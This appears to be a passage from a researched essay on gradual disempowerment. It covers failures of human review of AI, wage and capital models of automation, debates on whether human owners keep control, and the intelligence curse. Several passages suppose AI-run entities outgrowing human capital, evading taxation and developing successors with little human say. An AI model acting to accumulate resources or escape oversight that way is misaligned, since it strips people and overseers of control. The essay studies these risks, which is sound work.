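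Both experiments were small, and no patient's health depended on the answers. Doctors might check more carefully in a clinic, or they might check less, because a real system that is right 99 times in 100 gives them little reason to expect a mistake. In an August 2026 paper, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that an agent's repeated requests for approval may also lead people to pay less attention, according to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026).

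People also differ in how much of the work they do themselves. Fortune (2026) described a field experiment in which 244 consultants used the language model GPT-4 on a complex business problem. The researchers analysed nearly 5,000 exchanges and found three very different ways of working, all of which a company could describe as keeping a human in the loop. So when an employer reports that humans were involved in every decision, we learn little about how they took part.

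### What happens to the reviewer's skill

Reviewing also depends on skills that people acquired by doing the work themselves. The evidence on whether they keep those skills is thin, but one study has attracted wide attention. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) examined four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to spot growths in the bowel. The centres switched the software on or off according to the date, so their doctors still did some examinations without it.

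The researchers compared only unaided examinations. In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

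The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they do much of the looking. Adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed the result, but in the review *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) judged that other differences between the two groups of patients probably remained. The doctors also found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before.

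If the fall was real, three months seems a short time for doctors with an average of 28 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software's support become less motivated and less focused without it. Such a lapse would be easier to reverse than lost knowledge, but it would still matter if the software failed.

In the same data, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, no improvement on their unaided rate before it arrived. Randomised trials are more favourable to AI. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 of them, with more than 36,000 patients, in which the detection rate was 44.7 per cent with AI and 36.7 per cent without. Budzyń and colleagues think exposure to AI may have lowered the unaided rate in such trials, but Zhou replies that nobody can tell without examining how each trial chose its doctors. On this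 evidence, a hospital could reasonably use the software and also have its doctors work regularly without it.

### How far organisations have gone

*Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), the most detailed recent study of delegation at work, found that most of the companies it studied had people approving what AI drafted. It covered more than 20 companies in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing, and drew on interviews with executives, managers and employees between 2023 and 2025, according to MIT's business school. Workers were moving from carrying out tasks to supervising them. Doctors corrected notes that software had written from recordings of appointments, and staff at an investment firm edited proposals that software had assembled from approved text.

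Armstrong and Shah did not link these changes to significant layoffs or find a consistent effect on the skills jobs required. They found that some kinds of review depend on experience. A senior doctor can check a note quickly because she knows what a proper one looks like, but a novice may be unable to tell whether it is right. The companies were mostly large and long established, so they probably changed more slowly than others. They had only begun to discuss agents as the research ended.

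Software companies have delegated more to AI. Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generated 75 per cent of the company's new code, up from 50 per cent the previous autumn, with engineers approving the code, EconoTimes reported in *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Anthropic put AI's share of its merged code at 80 per cent in May, according to Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Google DeepMind said in October that AI wrote most of its production code but that a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*.

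The 88 per cent covers both people who wrote part of the code and people who only told the system what to build, so about one change in eight needed neither. The figure is better evidence that humans still set the goals than that they check the results. The lab is also delegating more than coding. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reported in November that AI agents already controlled part of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models. The same month, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

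Human review still slows software development, which suggests that some of the review is real. A study of more than 700 software firms, described in Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026), found that coding agents greatly increased how much code developers produced but not how much software their companies shipped. Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, identifies review as the next bottleneck. A company can respond by hiring more reviewers or asking them to check less. Cawley (2026), in *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code*, reported in November on a study that found checking had not kept pace, so many companies may be choosing to check less.

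Others choose in advance which decisions to delegate. MIT CISR, a research centre, recommends dividing decisions between people and AI by how ambiguous and risky they are. Its example is One New Zealand, a telecommunications company that was using more than 50 AI agents in early 2026. This at least makes delegation a choice that somebody has to defend, whereas when reviewers stop reading, decisions are often delegated without anyone having chosen to.

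### The legal requirement for human oversight

The EU's AI Act relies on human oversight as a safeguard for systems it classes as high-risk, including many of those used in hiring, lending, welfare and policing. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

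Most of these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed that the duties would apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and welfare, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. A company might try to avoid this restriction by having an employee sign off on each decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score from the German agency SCHUFA could itself count as an automated decision if lenders relied on it heavily, even though they formally had the power to decide otherwise.

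Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that oversight rules can make things worse. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. The rules still give agencies a reason to adopt flawed systems, since somebody will supposedly catch the mistakes. They also shift blame from the agency and the supplier to the caseworker who missed a mistake. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then decide whether to allow it.

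From 2014, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the category but did so in fewer than one in a hundred cases. AlgorithmWatch, a German research organisation, attributed this partly to clerks' lack of time and fear of their supervisors. A low figure alone does not prove neglect, because reviewers would also rarely overrule a very good system.

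Article 14 meets some of Green's criticism by requiring that overseers be able to overrule the system. But it sets no minimum time for a decision and no share of errors that overseers must catch. Its requirement that they stay aware of automation bias looks weak, because doctors in the Pakistan trial who had learned to judge AI critically still followed its mistakes.

### When review works

The reply to Green is that people oversee machines well in some jobs, and that reviewers fail mainly when they lack time, information or the power to refuse. Sweden's MASAI trial, with more than 100,000 women, is good evidence for this. An AI system scored each breast scan for risk, but a radiologist still read every scan. Two radiologists read the riskiest scans and one read each of the others, whereas in the comparison group two read every scan. Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital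 Health* in 2025 that the radiologists working with AI found 29 per cent more cancers and did 44 per cent less reading than those in the comparison group.

Radiologists have an advantage over the ministry's officials, because later tests usually reveal whether they were right. Where nobody learns the right answer, an employer can test reviewers with errors it has planted. Armstrong and Shah suggest planting these at random and rewarding the workers who catch them. If 12 of a reviewer's 240 daily cases contain a planted error, her employer will have 240 test results after 20 days, and the tests will take up 5 per cent of her time. The results will show whether she catches nine in ten errors or one in ten, which a record of her signatures would not show. The tests also give her a reason to keep reading the cases.

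How much a reviewer knows depends partly on how the system is designed. If the screen shows the evidence before the recommendation, an official can form her own view first. An organisation can also reduce how much needs review by limiting what the system may do. One technology company in the MIT study could not predict what a language model would write, so it uses the model only to sort customers' questions, and a simpler program sends a fixed reply. Utah's short list of acne treatments limits the system in a similar way.

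It is harder to give reviewers the power to refuse, because that has to include the power to stop the whole system. Suppose an official suspects that the ministry's system is rejecting valid claims. If stopping it would leave 100,000 people a day without a decision, she will probably wait until she is certain, while the rejections continue. She can act on a suspicion only if the ministry has kept enough trained staff to handle the most urgent claims by hand, but the ministry bought the system to save on their salaries.

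## Would people still steer the economy if their work were not needed?

The salaries the ministry saved had been its officials' income, and shops, builders and restaurants had decided what to offer partly based on what those officials bought. Most people steer the economy indirectly like this. They sell their work, which gives employers a reason to keep them content, and they spend their pay, which gives other firms a reason to make what they want. If AI systems did the work, people would need another source of money, most obviously capital, meaning machines, buildings, land and shares in the firms that own them. Much of the dispute about economic disempowerment is over whether owning capital would be enough.

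### Workers and customers

Kulveit and colleagues describe the modern economy as mainly people producing things for other people. As evidence, they say that about 60 per cent of American GDP, the value of everything the country produces in a year, pays for labour, and that consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP.

The first figure has probably dropped. It comes from an international database, and the more current American series define the labour share differently, so they can't update it exactly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts labour's share of non-farm business output at 53.0 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that employees' pay and benefits were 49.6 per cent of the whole economy's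 income in the same quarter. If the last quarter is similar, 2026 will be the first year since records began in 1929 in which workers received less than half of that income.

AI can't explain the whole fall. The Bureau's figure was 63.9 per cent in early 2000 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*), and most of the decline since then came before 2015, when no software could do general office work. Workers' hourly pay still rose 1.0 per cent more than prices in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but profits grew much faster and reached a record share of income.

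The labour share is also an imperfect measure of workers' influence. Air traffic controllers earn a tiny part of a country's income, but they can ground its flights because nobody else can do their job at short notice. Workers can lose this power well before they lose their wages. If a firm could replace its staff with software within a month, they would gain little by threatening to strike, even while it still employed all of them.

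Consumer spending has held up better. It was about 68 per cent of GDP in 2025, although households control somewhat less than that because the figure includes medical care that public insurance pays for. In the first official estimate for the third quarter of 2026, consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 3.8 per cent, slightly faster than the economy as a whole (Rainey, 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). The economist Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, attributes this growth to stock market gains. If he is right, consumers as a group are keeping their influence, but it is shifting from households that live on wages to households that own shares.

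### Why wages might rise before they collapse

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models what could happen to pay as AI approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as the ability to perform every task that people can. The model divides work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. Machines can do every task below a certain level, which rises as computing improves, and only people can do the rest. The tasks complement one another, so doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing less of another, just as a restaurant can't make up for a missing cook by washing more dishes.

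Let s be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the stock of machines, L the number of workers and A a measure of general productivity. With the degree of complementarity that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, output is

Y = A ÷ [s²/K + (1 − s)²/L]

The wage is the output that one more worker would add:

w = A(1 − s)²/L² ÷ [s²/K + (1 − s)²/L]²

These formulas hold until s reaches K/(K + L). After that, output is A(K + L) and the wage is A. Korinek and Suh start their simulations with 4.6 units of machines per worker. If that ratio stays fixed while machines learn to do more tasks, the formulas give the following results, with output and wages each set to 100 without automation.

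| Tasks that machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 30% | 196 | 189 | 96% |
| 50% | 329 | 270 | 82% |
| 60% | 420 | 282 | 67% |
| 70% | 509 | 233 | 46% |
| 80% | 558 | 125 | 22% |
| 82% or more | 560 | 100 | 18% |

Automation raises pay at first, because machines take over the easier tasks and the tasks that still need people become more valuable. But the displaced workers crowd into those remaining tasks, and once machines can do about 58 per cent of all tasks, further automation lowers the wage. At 82 per cent, there are more workers than the human tasks require, and the surplus workers have to compete with machines for tasks that machines can do. Because these workers would take anyone else's job, everybody's wage falls to what a unit of machinery earns, even though nearly a fifth of tasks still need a person. Output never falls,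 so the collapse in wages would not show up in GDP.

Investment can delay the collapse. Labour stays scarce as long as there are more than s/(1 − s) units of machines for each worker, which is 4 when machines can do 80 per cent of tasks, 9 at 90 per cent and 99 at 99 per cent. Wages therefore depend on a race between automation and the building of machines. Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of it:

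- Machines take over about 1 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. Investment keeps up, output grows by about 2 per cent a year and wages rise more or less in step, without limit.
- Machines can do everything within 20 years. Wages grow slightly, then collapse before automation is complete.
- Machines can do everything within five years. Wages collapse after about three.
- A burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse, but they start growing again around the ninth year, when there are enough machines to make workers scarce.

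In the last of these, full automation never arrives, but Korinek warns in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) that wages may still decline if automation goes too fast. A society could also choose to keep some jobs for people, such as judge and priest. Korinek and Suh find that enough of these jobs would keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. Slowing automation would help workers too, but society would give up more output every year.

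The model is more useful for the order of events than for their dates, because its designers chose how fast automation advances. It also gives a reason to be wary of treating rising wages as a sign of safety. In the table, workers' pay nearly triples before it falls, and at the peak they would have little reason to object to what was coming.

### Competition for land and energy

Korinek and Suh add to their model a resource in fixed supply, such as land, that earns a tenth of all income. Even in their mildest scenario, where there are always some tasks that only people can do, wages then peak after about ten years. By the twenty-fifth year they have fallen to the return on a unit of capital. The scarce resource makes further investment less and less worthwhile, so automation eventually outpaces the growth of capital.

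In the 2017 paper *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz speculated that superhuman AI might lead to a "Malthusian destiny". The economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that populations tend to grow until food runs short, which keeps most people close to subsistence. Machines can multiply much faster than people. If owners keep adding machines as long as each new one earns more than it costs to run, land and energy will become so expensive that the next machine barely breaks even. People also need land and energy, for food and housing, and at those prices someone who does the same work as a machine might not earn enough to live on. Korinek and Stiglitz also show that, under plausible conditions, a well-designed tax could compensate the people who would otherwise lose, even if machines came to dominate human labour.

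Kulveit and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain how people could face shortages in a booming economy. They add that the shortages would be uneven. Entertainment might be abundant because thinking would be cheap, but goods that use a lot of land or energy could become expensive, and firms could gradually stop making some of them for people.

The AI boom is already drawing resources away from housing. Rainey reported that American investment in home building fell at an annual rate of 3.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026 as data centres crowded it out, while investment in computers and related equipment grew at 37.4 per cent. Baker describes widespread reports that businesses can't find construction workers, partly because the government has deported many of them, and notes that investment in buildings other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025. But the companies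 that build data centres belong to human shareholders, so a couple who can't find a builder this year have lost out to other people.

A high price for a scarce resource also enriches whoever owns it. If AI companies bid for farmland, a family that owned some would grow rich, while a family that rented a flat would only pay more. Ownership of machines matters in the same way, but Korinek and Suh's model is of little help here because its households are all alike and own both labour and machines, whereas most people depend on wages alone. After wages collapse in the model's 20-year scenario, the economy grows by 18 per cent a year and these households receive all the gains.

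### If people own the machines

Suppose that people direct 90 units of capital, which grow by 5 per cent a year, and AI-run entities direct 10 units, which grow by 20 per cent. An AI-run entity might be a company whose systems reinvest all its profits and whose owners, if it has any, never intervene. After 20 years, people have 90 × 1.05²⁰, or about 239 units, and the AI-run entities have 10 × 1.2²⁰, or about 383. People have about 2.7 times as much capital as before, but their share of the total has fallen from 90 per cent to about 38 per cent. They lose their majority in the seventeenth year. This relative disempowerment happens without anyone taking capital from them.

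Now suppose that AI systems also invest people's capital and earn the same 20 per cent on it. After 20 years people have about 3,450 units, and their share is still 90 per cent, as it would be after a century. The AI systems are equally good in both cases. The outcome depends on whether people can get the same return as the AI-run entities, and whether the capital is still theirs in a sense that matters.

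In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that both conditions would hold. He accepts that people will stop earning wages, but if AI systems are not paid, the income that once went to workers will go to the owners of capital, who are people. These owners won't need special skill to keep up, because superhuman AI can invest for them. If AI systems do receive wages, those wages may be very low. Companies can add computing power quickly, so competition among AI systems would push their pay down to the cost of the computers they run on, leaving them nothing to save. If their pay stayed high, governments could tax more than half of it and give the money to people.

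The example can include taxes, and also the fact that people have to live on something.

| What happens to people's capital | Capital after 20 years | Share of all capital |
|---|---|---|
| It grows by 5% a year | 239 | 38% |
| AI systems invest it at 20% | 3,450 | 90% |
| AI systems invest it at 20%, but people spend 3 points of the return each year | 2,080 | 84% |
| It grows by 5%, and people receive and spend half of the AI-run entities' returns | 239 | 78% |
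| It grows by 5%, and people receive half of those returns and invest them at 5% | 320 | 83% |

A tax of half the returns is therefore a strong remedy, even if people remain poor investors. Their share eventually settles at two-thirds if they save the proceeds, but if they spend them it keeps falling towards zero, though much more slowly than without the tax. Spending erodes people's share even when they earn the full 20 per cent, because an entity with no family to feed can reinvest everything. If people spent 3 percentage points of that return each year, their share would fall to about 72 per cent after 50 years.

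This example groups all people together, regardless of how much capital each owns. Davidson says that only a small fraction of humans would own much capital, and that his argument points to a strong concentration of economic power among them. In the United States, the richest tenth of households own roughly nine-tenths of the shares that households hold. If capital in the example were divided like that, nine people in ten would have 9 of the 90 units between them. Most people could therefore have almost no say in the economy even if humanity's share stayed at 90 per cent for ever.

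### Can owners lose control of what they own?

Kulveit answered Davidson in the discussion below *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. They disagree partly about access to good investments. Kulveit argues, citing an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, that it is hard to own a slice of everything while technology is transforming the economy. A fund that tracks the stock market holds only listed companies, so if most of the growth comes from new private companies, its investors get something closer to the 5 per cent. Another defender of the argument pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, and that an AI adviser would not have changed this.

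Davidson replied that AI systems could invest for ordinary savers as venture capitalists do for their clients, and that this would fail only if the systems were badly misaligned. Another commenter added that rules against investing restrict AI systems at least as much as people, so AI gains no advantage from them. Davidson concluded that closed markets favour the people legally allowed to invest in them, at the expense of both other people and AI systems. This answers the claim that AI systems will end up with the wealth, but it doesn't help people who are shut out of those markets, such as a nurse with a pension fund.

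Ownership also depends on a state that enforces it. Kulveit argues that people in Britain and America think property rights are more stable than they are, and that people would depend on the state more once they lived on capital or taxes. Davidson asked why, given that property already depends entirely on the state. The reply was that wages limit the harm from losing property. Someone who earns £30,000 a year and loses savings of £20,000 has lost eight months' pay and can start again. A pensioner who loses her pension may go hungry. If nobody could earn a wage, everyone, including the rich, would be in the pensioner's position.

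This is a good reply, and Davidson only partly answers it. He grants that the state would matter more to people who relied on redistribution, but says that many would own capital and not need redistribution. But if the state confiscated their capital, owners who could no longer work would have no way to recover. He also suggests that the state could use taxes on AI to give everyone a stake that they must by law invest, drawing only the interest. Their income would then not depend on a new decision to redistribute each year. But they would still need the state to leave their stakes alone, and it might have less reason to do so once it no longer needed their work or taxes.

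Kulveit replied that people can own something in name and have no say over it. English kings once had a large say in customs duties and could spend the revenue. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs still collects duties in the King's name, but he doesn't set them or decide how the money is spent. Another commenter objected that kings did not lose these powers quietly. Parliament's side executed Charles I, and James II lost his throne after defying Parliament. On this reading, the history looks more like a takeover, after which later monarchs prudently gave up more power over time.

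Small shareholders may be a better comparison. A woman whose pension fund holds shares in 3,000 companies owns a little of each, but the fund's managers vote on her behalf, and she could not name most of the companies. She can eventually spend the money on whatever she likes, which the King can't do with customs revenue, but until then other people decide how it is invested. If AI systems managed the fund and also ran the companies, she might remain wealthy while no human decided where investment went.

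Davidson would happily let AI systems make as much money as possible for him without oversight, and he sees no competitive reason for them to own the capital. This is a strong point. A firm may fall behind its competitors if it makes its systems wait for human approval, but paying dividends to human shareholders doesn't slow it down. So competition is a much better explanation for owners giving up control of their companies than for owners losing the profits.

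His claim that AI systems could not save is weaker. One commenter argued that the same reasoning would imply that companies never grow, since competition should push their revenue down to their costs. In practice, some companies earn more than they spend, reinvest the difference and gain lasting advantages from their size. The commenter also doubted that governments could easily tax machine income, because an AI-run company could blur the line between what it consumes and what it spends on production. Davidson agreed that wages would probably not fall all the way to running costs. He also called this blurring an interesting way for the economy to shift towards AI systems' preferences without being taxed.

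Davidson has the stronger argument that humans as a group would not become poor, provided that AI systems really do work for their owners. He largely agrees with his opponents that most humans would lose their influence, and calls this power concentration. The remaining dispute is about the owners. Davidson thinks income is what matters and that people can use it to get what they want. Kulveit thinks income will not protect the owners for long if they have no say in how the economy develops.

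### Has AI begun to replace people?

Whether AI can replace people depends partly on how much paid work it can do without them. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on projects that clients had paid freelancers to complete, including animations, building designs and data analyses. The score is the share of projects on which judges consider the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. Agents have since become more capable.

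An agent that fails at most projects can still take work from people. Suppose a freelancer charges $500, and running an agent and checking its work costs $20. If the agent succeeded 2.5 per cent of the time, a client who tried it first and hired the freelancer only when it failed would pay $507.50 on average, more than hiring the freelancer directly. If the agent succeeded 40 per cent of the time, the client would pay $320. Freelancers would then lose four projects in ten, unless the lower price led clients to commission about two-thirds more projects. This assumes that the client can recognise poor work cheaply. Freelance projects are also unusually easy to hand over because, unlike most jobs, they come with a written brief and a clear end.

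Studies of employment in jobs exposed to AI appear to disagree. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones since late 2022, even after accounting for how well individual firms were doing. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Humlum and Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. They found almost no effect and could rule out an average change of more than 1 per cent.

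Both results could be right. A fall in the hiring of the youngest workers would barely change an average over workers of all ages, and Danish employers may have behaved differently from American ones. Both studies use data from 2025 or earlier, so they are poor evidence about 2026.

The most recent American figures show no general loss of work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that hours worked in non-farm businesses rose by 0.2 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while output rose by 2.3 per cent. New claims for unemployment benefit have fallen to their lowest level in decades, according to International Business Times. That means few people are losing jobs, but the claims figures mostly leave out graduates who never found one, since people who have not worked generally can't claim.

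National figures can also mislead when work moves between countries. To cut call centre costs, a company can replace an expensive worker with software, a cheaper worker abroad, or a cheaper worker abroad who uses software. If the third option is common, call centre employment in poorer countries could grow for years and then fall quickly once the software can do the job without a worker.

Even clear evidence of job losses would not by itself show that people were losing influence over the economy. Farming once employed most Americans and now employs fewer than 2 per cent, but the people who left farming found other work that employers needed, so they still had pay and bargaining power. A call centre worker who moves to a worse-paid office job loses income and some of her influence as a consumer, but she still has an employer who needs her.

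People can also lose influence while keeping their jobs. In late 2026 America has the lowest labour share on record but very few layoffs, so workers direct a shrinking share of the economy's income even though most are keeping their jobs. Employment figures would also not show a change inside firms. If the wholesaler kept all its buyers and paid them to approve orders that they no longer read, it would report no job losses. The buyers would still spend their wages and so have influence as customers, but they would have almost no influence as workers, because the firm could dismiss them all and still place every order.

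## Would governments still answer to citizens they did not depend on?

Governments now depend on their citizens to pay taxes, to serve as soldiers, police officers and clerks, and to obey with little supervision. Kulveit and colleagues think this is partly why governments look after them. If AI systems did the work and kept order, a government could neglect most citizens and lose little by it.

Citizens could still vote, but elections have force because people act on the results. A president who loses an election and refuses to leave needs officials to keep following his orders and police to clear the streets, and he may not find enough who will. Nobody knows how well elections would protect people who had no other bargaining power.

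### Taxes, service and obedience

Drago and Laine (2025) point out in *The Intelligence Curse* that a government that lives on taxes gains when people earn more, so it has a selfish reason to pay for schools, roads and honest courts. Suppose a girl's education costs £100,000 and raises her lifetime earnings by £400,000. If the government takes 35 per cent in tax, it gets back £140,000, a profit of £40,000. If competition from AI cuts the rise in her earnings to £200,000, the government gets back only £70,000, a loss of £30,000. It then has no financial reason to educate her, although the education is still worth twice what it cost. Drago and Laine argue that the state will lose its incentive to fund schools even if parents go on preferring human teachers, a preference that some people expect will save teaching from automation.

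People who serve the state can also refuse. In 1972 President Nixon's staff gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the American tax service, a list of political opponents to investigate, and he locked it in a safe. In August 1991, officers of the KGB unit that was supposed to storm the Russian parliament refused, and the coup in Moscow collapsed within days. A tax service run by AI systems that did whatever the White House asked would have started the audits, and automated weapons could replace the officers.

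Governments used to need many people to enforce obedience. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff and some 180,000 informers to watch 16 million people, roughly one watcher for every 60 inhabitants. The state had to pay, flatter or frighten every one of those watchers. Software that reads messages and recognises faces needs far fewer people. It also makes mass disobedience harder, because the police can find out before people have organised.

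Pensioners are a problem for this theory. They pay less tax than workers, don't serve in armies and could hardly go on strike, yet rich countries spend about 8 per cent of GDP on public pensions and politicians are afraid to cut them. Votes alone seem to give people considerable influence over governments. A defender of the theory could answer that pensioners live among people whom the government does need, and that today's workers protect pensions because they expect to draw them. Almost everyone being in the pensioners' position has not yet happened in any country, so there is no direct evidence of how a government would behave.

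### Law that people cannot read

Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and eventually what the law is. A British claimant with savings above £16,000 can't receive the main working-age benefit. She can check that rule in a minute, a newspaper can print it, and a member of Parliament can propose £20,000 instead. Suppose the welfare ministry's AI system replaces the rule with a 400-variable formula, which it recalculates every week to predict need more accurately. Decisions may improve on average, but the claimant can no longer work out what she will get, her lawyer can't show that a decision broke the rule, and the member of Parliament has no figure to amend.

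Courts have already accepted a mild version of this. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld Eric Loomis's six-year prison sentence, although the judge had seen a risk score from software whose seller kept its method secret. But the court ruled that such a score must not determine a sentence, and required a written warning about the score's limits.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson suggests that many problems of political oversight could be fixed if everyone had an AI system to represent their political interests. The claimant's system could calculate her expected payment from the formula, and she could compare the result with what the ministry paid. This would work much less well if the ministry kept the formula secret. A government might also keep the most capable systems for itself, especially if it thought citizens could use them to organise effective protests.

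### How much governments have handed over

Machine-written law already exists on a small scale. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil passed an ordinance about stolen water meters, and the councillor who proposed it revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. The United Arab Emirates announced in April 2025 that a new office would use AI to help draft laws and suggest amendments, and expected this to make lawmaking up to 70 per cent faster. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini write first drafts of its regulations.

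Governments are using more AI in administration. The US Government Accountability Office found that 11 federal agencies listed 1,110 uses of AI in 2024, up from 571 a year earlier, with generative AI uses rising from 32 to 282. These counts don't show how much decision-making agencies have handed to the systems. The British government gave an AI assistant to 20,000 civil servants in late 2024, and they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own trial of the same assistant and found no evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive.

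Police mostly use these systems to work out where to look. London's Metropolitan Police reported that its live facial recognition cameras scanned more than 3 million faces in the year to September 2025, leading to 962 arrests and ten false alerts. Officers still chose whom to stop, but the cameras let the force check faces against a watchlist on a scale that used to require a great many officers.

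None of this has yet ended governments' dependence on taxpayers. In the 2024 fiscal year, individual income and payroll taxes supplied about 84 per cent of US federal revenue, and corporate income tax about 11 per cent. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30 per cent of Norway's and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine suggest that it would be a warning sign if taxes on AI companies and their customers reached shares like those of oil, because governments would then have much less financial reason to care whether people had work.

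### The intelligence curse and the oil states

Drago and Laine's "intelligence curse" takes its name from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to be poorer and worse governed than one would expect. A ruler who can sell oil doesn't need a skilled population to tax. Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies that earn their money from AI will likewise stop benefiting from investing in people. They expect the effect to be stronger than with oil, since AI could replace officials and soldiers as well as taxpayers. Oil also runs out, which gives an oil state some reason to prepare its people for other work.

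Political scientists have argued for 25 years about whether oil has this effect. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 to test whether a country's reliance on oil exports predicted its score on a ten-point democracy scale five years later. He controlled for the country's income, its earlier score, the Muslim share of its population and whether it belonged to the OECD, a group of rich countries. Each additional percentage point of GDP from oil exports was associated with a score about 0.035 points lower. For Kuwait and Nigeria, where oil exports were about 45 per cent of GDP, that is a difference of about 1.5 points.

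Other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and the proceeds mostly go to private sellers rather than the government. The estimated effect was also much larger in poor countries. In a country of 20 million people, a new oil field that exported $10 billion a year would lower the score by 0.93 points if average income was $800, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

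These figures come largely from comparing different countries, and oil states may differ from others in ways that Ross could not measure. One remedy is a fixed-effects model, which compares each country with itself at other times. When Ross tried this, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect, a result he reported in a footnote. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo also compared countries with themselves, using data from 1800 to 2006, and found no resource curse. Of 53 countries that relied on resources, they classed 45 as helped or unaffected by them.

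Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that Haber and Menaldo were right only about the period before the 1970s. No country produced much oil per person before 1918, and for decades afterwards a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. In the 1970s governments nationalised the industry and took the money themselves. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of the oil producers. The effect also appears when each country is compared with itself over time.

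Ross drew this dividing line after the argument had started, while defending his own finding, which is a reason for a little suspicion. But the nationalisations give an independent reason to draw it there, and the result holds for any dividing year from 1982 to 1990. The result is also what the dependence theory would predict, since the oil had been in the ground all along but hindered democracy only once rulers received the money.

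If independent income makes rulers less accountable, losing it should make them more so. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) examined 36 countries whose oil production peaked and then fell for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, relative to the general trend among these countries, and by about 13 points where the peak came after 1980. Government revenue fell by about 10 per cent of GDP over the first ten years, while protests and electoral competition increased. The countries remained much less democratic than those without oil, and other events might have coincided with the peaks, though Andersen and colleagues think this unlikely.

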